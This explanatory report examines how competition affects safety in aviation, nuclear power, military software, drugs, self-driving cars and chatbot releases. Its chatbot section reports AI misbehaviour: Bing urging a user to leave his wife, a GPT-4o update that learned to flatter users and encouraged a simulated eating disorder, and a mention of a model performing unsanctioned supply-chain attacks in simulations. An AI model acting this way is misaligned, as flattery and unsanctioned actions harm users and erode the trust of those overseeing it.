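| Airlines | Period | Risk of death per flight |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1971–78 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| All | 1979–86 | 1 in 7.4 million |
| Established before deregulation | 1979–86 | 1 in 11.8 million |
| New after deregulation | 1979–86 | 1 in 870,000 |

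The last figure depends on only three crashes, because 16 of the 19 new airlines had no passenger deaths. Studies that also count non-fatal accidents, which are more common, mostly found new airlines no worse than old ones. One found that new airlines had fewer than half as many accidents per flight. However, Oster and Zorn found that new airlines had more accidents caused by pilot error, so some of them may have hired less experienced pilots or given their pilots less training.

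GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1987) notes that the FAA kept its safety role after Congress deregulated airline prices and routes, although the agency had not kept its standards up to date or ensured that airlines followed them. In 1978, the FAA also tightened the rules for commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes and were replacing jets in many small towns. The new rules required better pilot qualifications, training, maintenance and equipment. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, the death rate among commuter passengers fell by more than half, mostly because there were fewer accidents involving equipment failure, pilot error and weather. Because competition and stricter rules came at the same time, the improvement doesn't show that competition itself made commuter flying safer.

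### When airlines lose money

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, found that an airline's finances affect its safety. She compared 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986, using each airline's profit margin in one year to predict its accidents in the next. A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

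That estimate is only marginally significant, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. This makes it less likely that the relationship exists only because good managers achieve both high profits and few accidents. The relationship was strongest at the smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear effect. Large airlines may find it easier to borrow in a bad year, or the FAA may watch them more closely.

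This finding is compatible with the fall in accidents after 1978 because the two results come from different comparisons. Rose's 1990 study compared airlines with one another after removing changes that affected the whole industry in a given year, such as better aircraft. The industry-wide figures include those changes. If competition had reduced every airline's margin by five percentage points, accidents would, by Rose's estimate, have been about 5% more frequent than otherwise. Without this pressure, the industry's accident rate would have fallen by 56% instead of 54%, a difference too small to detect in the yearly figures.

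Competition can therefore make a financially weak airline more dangerous while the industry as a whole becomes safer. But low profits can also result from a recession or expensive fuel, so Rose's estimate measures the effect of financial pressure rather than of competition.

In a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, Peter Madsen found that airlines were safest when their profits were either well above or well below their recent level, according to BYU, the university that announced the study. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. This conflicts with a simple rule that poorer airlines are less safe. One possible explanation is that managers are most tempted to cut safety spending when a small saving would let them reach their target. If so, competition would affect safety most when a prize seemed just within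 reach, a position similar to that of the capable laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model.

### Nuclear plants that had to compete

Airlines were all deregulated at the same time, but only about half of US nuclear reactors were, so economists could compare the deregulated reactors with the rest. From the late 1990s, utilities sold the deregulated reactors to independent companies that had to sell electricity at market prices. The other reactors stayed with utilities whose prices were set by regulators to cover their costs.

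Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change at those that were not, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if yearly safety problems fell from ten to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others, Hausman would attribute two of the four avoided problems to the sale and the other two to improvements that reached every reactor. The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the sales. Hausman also adjusted for differences in the reactors' size and technology.

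Critics had expected the new owners to cut corners. Hausman instead found improvements at the sold reactors, relative to the others, in four measures:

- initiating events, which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction
- fires
- serious enforcement actions by the regulator
- workers' exposure to radiation

The estimates are imprecise because these problems are rare. They are still notable because the sold reactors also ran more, which gave equipment more opportunities to fail while operating. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the sales increased generation by ten percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

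Hausman's explanation is that the new owners had more to lose from a shutdown. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so it earns a large profit on each hour of operation. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour, each day of shutdown costs its owner $960,000 in revenue. An owner can avoid some of these losses by maintaining the reactor well, but a utility that can recover its costs through regulated prices has less reason to do so.

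An owner could also keep a faulty reactor running to avoid the same losses. Hausman's explanation therefore depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and Hausman warned that the result might not hold under weaker rules. Owners may also not pay for repairs at a plant near retirement, since they have few future profits to protect. Limits on liability mean that owners would not pay the full cost of a catastrophe, and the study could not directly measure the risk of one.

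Later work weakened the evidence that safety improved. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected problems with the data and methods used to study initiating events. After these corrections, the estimated effect of the sales was much smaller, and it was statistically insignificant if the analysis excluded 2008 and 2009. The corrected results don't suggest that competition made the reactors less safe, and the paper doesn't address Hausman's other three measures. The most cautious interpretation is that the sales did no detectable harm and may have improved safety slightly.

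Licensing reviews by outside regulators seem to have had a more lasting effect. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) examined how long regulators reviewed each US reactor before licensing it to operate. Reactors with longer reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, even after adjustment for many other differences. Reviewers may have found faults during the extra time, although a correlation can't prove this. If they did, nuclear power has a trade-off between speed and safety, but competition between plants already operating doesn't affect it.

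### A slow route to a collision at sea

Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that the US military's slow way of buying software has made its systems more dangerous. If haste were the main cause of accidents, projects that take many years should instead be fairly safe.

The military has traditionally developed software through a "waterfall" process. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and users test it near the end. By then the contractor has settled the basic design, so changing it is slow and expensive. Sailors or soldiers may report a confusing screen and still have to use it in an emergency.

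The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* had such a system. On 21 August 2017 it turned suddenly across the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and the collision killed ten sailors. Its steering software contributed in several steps:

1. In 2008 the Navy announced a contract with Northrop Grumman for a computerised bridge and navigation system. The Navy did not consult its own experts on how people use machines when it modernised the system.
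2. The design replaced mechanical throttles, which sailors can feel moving, with touch screens. Crews found the displays so hard to read that they ignored fault warnings.
3. The ship's commander could not understand some of the automatic functions during sea trials and got used to running the system in backup mode, which removed some safeguards.
4. About an hour before the collision, the commander switched to backup mode again. This let sailors at different stations take over the steering, and the crew lost track of which station controlled each propeller.

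The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely. When the Navy asked crews after the accident, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back.

Nine years passed between the contract and the collision, and nobody has shown that pressure from a competing navy or company caused the poor design. The crew was also exhausted and badly trained, partly because the Navy was short of staff and kept its ships in the region very busy. Better training might have prevented the collision, as might talking to sailors about the design in 2008.

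A slow process can also delay a known fix. Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer lost accuracy when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists had already written a fix but did not treat it as urgent because they didn't expect soldiers to leave the computer running for so long.

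Ding contrasts these failures with software from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that releases early versions and revises them with users. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, its flight-planning tool began to fail because it had far more flights than it could handle. The team repaired it within 12 hours while in contact with the people planning the flights, and the evacuation carried more than 120,000 people. Kessel Run shows that quick work can be safe when users can report problems and developers can fix them, but this is a single success, and a planning error is less dangerous than a missile fired by mistake.

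Ding studied three accidents and one success, so the cases can't show how much the waterfall process raises the accident rate. There was sometimes haste, too. Government auditors found that the Army had put an earlier version of the Patriot into production even though tests had revealed major problems. Leaving testing until the end makes this more tempting, because by then any serious repair would mean missing the delivery date.

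### Competition, recalls and broken rules

Generic drugs provide evidence in the other direction. Once a drug's patent expires, other companies can sell copies. They compete mainly on price because every copy must have the same effect. In *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018) compared how much competition drugs faced with their recalls for manufacturing faults.

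*Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk* (Roddel, 2018) covers 939 recalls by 64 companies between 2002 and 2014. More competition was associated with more recalls of drugs that could kill or injure patients, but with fewer recalls for minor faults such as labelling mistakes. Managers have little choice about recalling a dangerous drug but can often ignore a minor fault, so the pattern suggests that competition lowered quality and made companies less willing to admit small problems. A count of all recalls would partly hide the decline in quality, because the fall in minor recalls offsets some of the rise in serious ones.

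George Ball also told Business Insider that strong competition predicted worse results in FDA factory inspections. In *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up*, published in The Conversation, Ball reported that inspection results predicted later recalls only if the inspector had never visited the factory before. An external check can thus become less effective as inspectors get to know the managers. Ball estimated that sending a new inspector each time would cost less than $1 million a year.

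Chen, Su and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about competition in a much larger study, *Do product market threats discipline corporate misconduct?*, which covered 8,427 publicly traded American firms from 2000 to 2018. They measured competition by how closely the words in a firm's product descriptions matched the changes in its rivals' descriptions, and they counted penalties for breaking federal rules. Workplace safety accounted for 39.5% of the violations, more than any other category.

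| Level of competition | Share of yearly records with a violation |
|---|---|
| Lowest third | 17% |
| Highest third | 7.4% |

Part of this gap arises because firms with violations tend to be larger. After adjusting for size, industry and other differences, Chen and colleagues calculated that a one-standard-deviation increase in competition was associated with 31.5% lower penalties. They multiplied the effect of a one-point increase by the standard deviation, 3.55; compounding the effect instead gives about 28%. Violations also fell in industries where large tariff cuts had exposed firms to more foreign competition, but Chen and colleagues avoided claiming that competition was the cause.

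Chen and colleagues explain their finding by arguing that customers, workers and investors can leave an offending firm more easily when they have alternatives. The drug study suggests that this may fail for generic medicines because patients can't see how carefully a company made a pill and may never learn that a fault caused an illness. Neither study measures accidents directly, and Chen and colleagues could count only violations that the authorities discovered and punished. Together, the studies suggest that the effect of competition depends partly on whether anyone can notice unsafe work.

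### Why some companies gain from being safe

Several conditions help make safety profitable for airlines and nuclear plants. They make repeated sales, so an accident can cost them years of future income. Their serious accidents are hard to hide, and they or their insurers must pay for at least some of the harm. Inspectors can stop them from operating, and accident investigators or industry bodies collect reports that every company can learn from. Nuclear power companies fund their own monitoring body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Wolak and Taylor credit it with giving plants strong incentives to reduce risk, but warn that changes in the electricity industry may require changes to this system.

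Customers alone are a weak safeguard. Savage observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, even though it may be the most important quality of a flight. The studies Rose reviewed found that an airline's shares fell by about 2.3% in the two days after a fatal crash caused by pilot error. Higher insurance costs explained a third to a half of that loss. Before deregulation, crashes had almost no effect on how many people flew with the airline. After deregulation, an airline that had a crash lost the equivalent of 10 to 15% of one month's traffic, perhaps because passengers had more alternatives, but this estimate comes from only 13 crashes.

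Investors seem to respond more to regulators than to crashes. After a DC-10 airliner crashed in Chicago in 1979, killing 273 people, its manufacturer's shares fell by about 10% in four days. They fell by another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10. When another DC-10 crashed in 1989 and the FAA did not ground the fleet, the shares hardly moved. Many passengers avoided the aircraft at first, but most had returned within eight weeks.

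A race for a one-time prize lacks some of these conditions, but not necessarily all of them:

| Condition | In a race for a one-time prize |
|---|---|
| Repeated sales | Mostly absent, because much of the reward comes from a single success |
| Visible accidents | Present if outsiders can observe the work, as with a public rocket launch |
| Liability | Weak if nobody can trace the harm, or if it exceeds what the developer can pay |
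| Inspectors | Possible, if a government gives them the power to stop every competitor |
| Pooled incident reports | Difficult, because a report may reveal a team's methods or progress |

Only the first condition, having future sales to protect, conflicts with racing itself. A racer without them has less reason to prevent accidents, like the owner of a nuclear plant that is about to close. Companies can race under inspection, as the Covid-19 vaccine makers did when they all had to satisfy the same regulator. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that even an industry with all five conditions can fail if the inspectors leave too much of the checking to the company.

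### Safeguards that followed accidents

These industries also owe their good safety records to lessons learned from many years of fatal accidents. In 1928 and 1929, American aircraft had about one accident for every million miles flown. *Airline Safety*, from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favours deregulation, estimates that the same rate today would mean nearly 7,000 fatal accidents a year. By the time airlines began to compete on price in 1978, investigators had been learning from crashes for decades, so competition in 1928 might have had a very different effect.

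Nuclear power followed a similar pattern, with formal reviews after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. But American regulators were already reviewing reactors before licensing them when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, so a government can require outside approval without waiting for a disaster.

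An industry can also learn from small failures that kill no one. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* notes that severe nuclear accidents often develop from earlier anomalies and incidents, which operators can look for. An industry can learn this way only if small failures come before the first catastrophe and competitors share what they learn. Aviation had many crashes to learn from, and each killed a limited number of people. A laboratory virus that spreads around the world could kill millions before anyone could improve the rules.

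## Self-driving cars: Uber's fatal test crash and its rivals

Companies developing self-driving cars competed before detailed safety rules existed for them, whereas airlines and nuclear plants already had such rules when they began to compete on price. Several of the self-driving companies hoped to open robotaxi services, which carry paying passengers without a driver. Google started first, in 2009, with the project that became Waymo. General Motors (GM) owned another competitor, Cruise. The ride-hailing company Uber founded its Advanced Technologies Group in 2015. On 18 March 2018, one of the group's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona.

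### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving software and sensors. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 pm Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing, as the car approached at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

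| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Its prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately travelling along the next lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving, then travelling along the next lane |
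| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked only after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Working out which way something is moving requires at least two positions, so the software kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to allow for pedestrians away from crossings, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

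By the time the software predicted a collision, preventing it would have required harder braking than Uber allowed, a limit of about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. Uber had designed the software to respond to such an emergency in three steps:

1. It held back braking for one second, without alerting the operator, in case the danger was a false alarm or the operator took over.
2. If braking within the limit could still prevent the crash, it then braked.
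3. If not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually. It did not brake hard merely to make the impact less severe.

Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the braking system's sensors worked perfectly. The system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

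### One operator instead of two

These decisions left the operator as the main protection against a crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time.

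Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record what the software did. It then gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a new tablet. Uber told the NTSB that this let it run more test cars. Some employees had raised safety concerns about the change, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018).

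A second person might have seen Herzberg, or made the operator less willing to watch television. People are poor at watching for rare failures in a machine that usually works, a problem called automation complacency. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and this run of safe trips made a dangerous practice feel normal, as with the normalization of deviance at NASA.

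Before the crash, between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators using their phones and dismissed nine of them. Cameras filmed every operator, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's self-driving group had engineers working on the safety of the technology but no separate division or manager for the safety of its road tests.

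The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with automation complacency, which it called "a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced, also contributed. The NTSB did not mention competition in its findings or its statement of the probable cause.

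### How far behind Uber was

The evidence of a race comes mainly from journalists. In January 2018 Eric Meyhofer, who led Uber's self-driving group, said Uber would remove its backup drivers at about the same time as its competitors, which expected to do so by 2019. Claims Journal's *Uber Nearing Self-Driving Cars Without Human Backup Driver* (2018) quotes him: "We're going aggressively too". He also promised that Uber would wait until the cars had proved safe.

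ABC15's *Uber's vision for self-driving cars unclear after pedestrian death in Arizona*, which carries a New York Times investigation, reports from internal documents that Uber wanted approval to start testing a self-driving car service in Arizona by the end of 2018. Uber was pushing its test cars to cover more miles there. Waymo was already ahead in the same metropolitan area, Phoenix. In an application for a driverless permit, it described running cars there without a test driver, in places where it had first tested extensively.

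Companies also recorded how far their cars travelled before a human had to take over:

| Company | Place | Miles per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | California, 2017 | Nearly 5,600 |
| Cruise | California | 1,250 |
| Uber | Arizona, March 2017 | About 1 |
| Uber | Arizona, March 2018 | Struggling to reach a target of 13 |

The Waymo figure and Uber's 2018 figure come from Wakabayashi (2018), *Uber’s self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash*. The Cruise figure comes from Lee (2018), and Uber's earlier figure comes from BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*.

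These numbers aren't fully comparable, because the companies drove on different roads and Cruise's figure covers only safety-related interventions. A developer can also improve its figure by letting the software continue where a more careful company would have a human take over. But Waymo's figure was more than 400 times Uber's target, and differences in counting can't easily explain a gap that large.

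Uber's managers also received a direct warning. Efrati reports in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* that a manager emailed colleagues about the dangers five days before the crash. Fortune (2018) identifies the manager as Robbie Miller, who ran Uber's self-driving truck operations, and quotes his email, which said the cars were "routinely in accidents". Miller wrote that in February a car had been damaged nearly every other day, usually because of mistakes by the operator or the technology.

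The NTSB's figures are less alarming. They show 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's car. Miller may also have counted minor damage and accidents while a human was driving, which would explain part of the difference.

### Whether the race caused the crash

The change to one operator is the most likely link between the race and Herzberg's death. It let Uber run more cars and so drive more test miles, which Uber wanted in order to reach a target date close to its rivals'. No published document shows that a manager accepted the extra danger to catch Waymo, but it is a reasonable inference. Wakabayashi drew a similar conclusion in an interview reported in Inverse's *Uber's Self-Driving Car Crisis Began Before Arizona Crash*, attributing Uber's troubles partly to starting years after Waymo.

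Uber also had reasons to hurry that didn't depend on a rival. It was losing billions of dollars, planned to go public by the end of 2019 and hoped to eliminate the cost of drivers. Its new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the self-driving group. Employees told Business Insider that the group turned off emergency braking partly to impress Khosrowshahi on a ride planned for around April. Uber told the NTSB that it held back braking because false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Both accounts may be true, since sudden stops would also have spoiled the ride. The pressure the employees described came from inside the company.

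Without Waymo, Uber would probably still have tested self-driving cars and might still have saved money by using one operator per car. But it would have had less reason to expand testing while its software needed so much human intervention. The crash is therefore moderately good evidence that racing raises accident risk, stronger than Challenger but weaker than Soyuz 1. It only partly fits Stafford and colleagues' prediction about capable laggards, because in their model a developer as far behind as Uber might have given up.

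Making its cars safer did slow Uber down. It stopped testing for nine months after the crash, and engineers then changed the radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. They also removed the one-second delay and made the software remember an object's earlier positions. Uber put a second person back in each car and began monitoring operators' attention as they drove. In Uber's simulation, the updated software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. But when testing resumed, the cars drove at no more than 25 mph around a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

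A requirement for outside approval might have forced some of these changes earlier. In 2016 Uber tested in San Francisco without a state permit, arguing that it didn't need one because its cars had safety drivers. California cancelled the registrations of all 16 cars. Arizona had no comparable approval process, so California's rules didn't protect people in Tempe.

### Cruise's accident in San Francisco

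Cruise was expanding quickly in 2023. In August, California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state asked the company to halve its fleet there.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Cruise, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her underneath. She was seriously injured.

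Cruise then failed to tell regulators clearly about the dragging. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), some employees knew of it but didn't tell the colleagues who met officials the next day. Those colleagues learned of it while watching the video with the officials. Cruise's leaders focused on making sure journalists knew that another car had caused the first collision, and didn't correct the public account.

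California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the company soon paused its driverless services everywhere. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive and other senior managers resigned. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

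It is harder to connect this accident to a race. Fewer cars on the road would have lowered the chance of an accident, but there is no public evidence that Cruise skipped a test that would have revealed the fault. The concealment came after the injury, so it can't have been the cause. *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reports that GM blamed poor leadership. The main investigation, by a law firm working for both GM and Cruise, leaves the role of commercial pressure unclear. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the firm's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's.

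### Whether caution cost Waymo its lead

Waymo outlasted both rivals. Uber gave its self-driving group to another developer, Aurora, in a deal announced in December 2020. Earlier that year, a manager had warned Khosrowshahi that the car still struggled with "simple routes", according to a report quoted by Slashdot. Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 250,000 a week in May 2025. Waymo drove 3.3 million test miles in California in 2025, compared with 1.2 million for Zoox, another rival, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog.

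In 2025 researchers compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. They estimated that over 56.7 million miles without a driver, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes injuring pedestrians. But the researchers worked for Waymo, and they had to estimate how many minor human crashes went unreported. Philip Koopman, an independent specialist in self-driving safety, has argued that Waymo hasn't driven far enough to establish its death rate. At the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have averaged fewer than one death over the distance in the study.

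Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that injures nobody. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. A good average record therefore doesn't show that every step of the expansion was safe.

Waymo's lead may have allowed it to be cautious, so its success doesn't prove that caution wins races. It started six years before Uber and had funding from Google's parent company, Alphabet. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities also chooses more safety the further ahead it is. But there is no sign that Waymo lost its lead by being cautious, while Uber lost nine months of testing and Cruise lost its permit because of their accidents.

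Uber has since returned to the competition, using other companies' technology. According to Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026), it has up to $10 billion in potential robotaxi investments. One of its partners, Nuro, averaged 646 miles between interventions in California in 2025, down from 2,044 the year before.

Cruise lost its permit 22 days after its accident because the car hit someone on a public street, cameras recorded it and the state could stop the service. A careless developer whose failures were harder to see might have kept operating and overtaken a careful one.

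## Chatbots released under competitive pressure

No company needed approval to release a chatbot in San Francisco, whereas Cruise needed a state permit to carry passengers there. A chatbot is a program that holds a written conversation. Modern ones use a language model, which learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within ten weeks Microsoft and Google had both announced their own chatbots.

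### Bing and Bard

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, unveiled a version of its search engine, Bing, with a built-in chatbot. "The race starts today," its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the launch. Bing had about 3% of the search market and Google about 90%. Google had announced its chatbot, Bard, a day earlier, but didn't open it to the public until 21 March.

Microsoft already had signs of trouble in November 2022, when a user complained on its support forum that Sydney, an earlier version of the chatbot, was rude and insulting. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it.

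The public soon saw similar behaviour. The new Bing insisted to one user that the year was still 2022. In a two-hour conversation with Roose, it wrote that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft explained that long conversations could confuse the model. Ten days after the launch, the company limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day, then relaxed the limits over the following weeks.

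Google's chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope in an advertisement. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value on the day journalists reported the mistake. In April 2023 Nico Grant and Karen Weise reported in the New York Times that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had recommended against releasing Bard because they thought its answers were inaccurate and dangerous. The reviewers' director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their report, but said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks.

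Google is the clearer example of a company changing a safety decision because of a rival. In 2021 it demonstrated a language model similar to ChatGPT but kept it from the public, partly because mistakes could damage its reputation. It reconsidered once ChatGPT became popular. Microsoft was hurrying even before ChatGPT came out. In an October 2022 recording obtained by the newsletter Platformer, a manager described strong pressure from Nadella to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. But Microsoft was also thinking of a competitor, since it hoped to take search customers from Google. That makes it similar to the capable laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model.

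Both releases caused more embarrassment than harm, and Microsoft could restrict its chatbot for every user at once. A company that can correct a fault so easily has less reason to look for it before release.

### Months of testing become days

OpenAI allowed six months for safety testing of GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. It spent much less time on GPT-4o, which it launched on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Pranshu Verma and colleagues reported in the Washington Post that July that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests into one week and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. Jan Leike, who led its research on keeping AI under control, resigned days after the launch. He had disagreed with the company's leaders over safety, according to Windows Central's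 *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that the first results, based on incomplete data, indicated that GPT-4o was safe enough to release, but that a later analysis found it more persuasive than OpenAI's standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment rated the persuasion risk as medium, which was within its limit for release.

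By April 2025 OpenAI had cut the time for testing again. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report that testers were getting only days. One current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which names Google, Meta and xAI as the competitors OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of. The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, and *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that they described fewer resources for testing as well as less time.

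OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the story, OpenAI referred the newsletter to its updated Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for dangerous capabilities.

Whether automation can make up for lost testing time depends on how long a danger takes to find. Suppose testers need 60 days on average to find a flaw, and have the same chance of finding it each day. The probability that they find it within t days is 1−e^(−t/60), which is 95% for six months of testing but only 11% for one week. If automation made each day ten times as productive, they would have a 69% chance of finding the flaw in a week. The Financial Times quoted a former GPT-4 tester who said that some dangerous capabilities had been discovered only two months into the tests.

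The most direct claim that this hurry contributed to a death comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August, alleging that OpenAI had brought forward GPT-4o's launch to beat Google and had compressed months of planned safety tests into a week. OpenAI denied causing his death. Even if the allegation about the launch date is true, longer testing would have helped only if it had covered the danger of long, intimate conversations. OpenAI also had 11 months after the launch to find and correct the fault.

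### Late safety reports

Companies often describe their tests in a document called a system card or model card. In 2025 some of these documents came out late or not at all:

| Model | Release | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No system card at release |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | The following month |

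Google called its March release experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not advanced enough to need a separate system card. A late document doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor, because a company may finish testing a model before it finishes writing about it. But until the document appears, outsiders can't tell whether the company was careful, so customers and investors can't reward it for being careful.

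OpenAI was more punctual with GPT-6.2, publishing the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November 2026, the release date that the AI security company Gray Swan lists for the model. The card covers the model's biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities and its ability to improve AI. OpenAI had also let a British government body test an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

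It is easier to establish that these tests took place than how long they lasted. The institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 seven weeks later. Six months of testing for each finished version would hardly fit that schedule. Successive versions may be similar enough for some results from one to apply to the next, but a small change to a model can create a new problem, as OpenAI discovered in 2025.

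### The update that flattered its users

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began to agree with almost anything its users wrote, a behavior AI researchers call sycophancy. It praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and supported impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT to encourage them to go hungry, and it did.

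OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the model became sycophantic. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought this reward had combined with other changes, which had each looked useful when tested separately, to weaken the main reward that kept sycophancy in check.

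An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer earns 1 point from the main reward and 0.4 from user ratings, while a flattering answer earns 0.6 and 1. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.88 to 0.68. If the two rewards count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.70, and the model can learn to flatter without anyone intending it.

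OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

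OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the expert testers did not name it as the problem. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable test results, and released the update because users liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". Before the Challenger launch, Morton Thiokol's engineers had similarly suspected a danger but couldn't support their warning with convincing figures.

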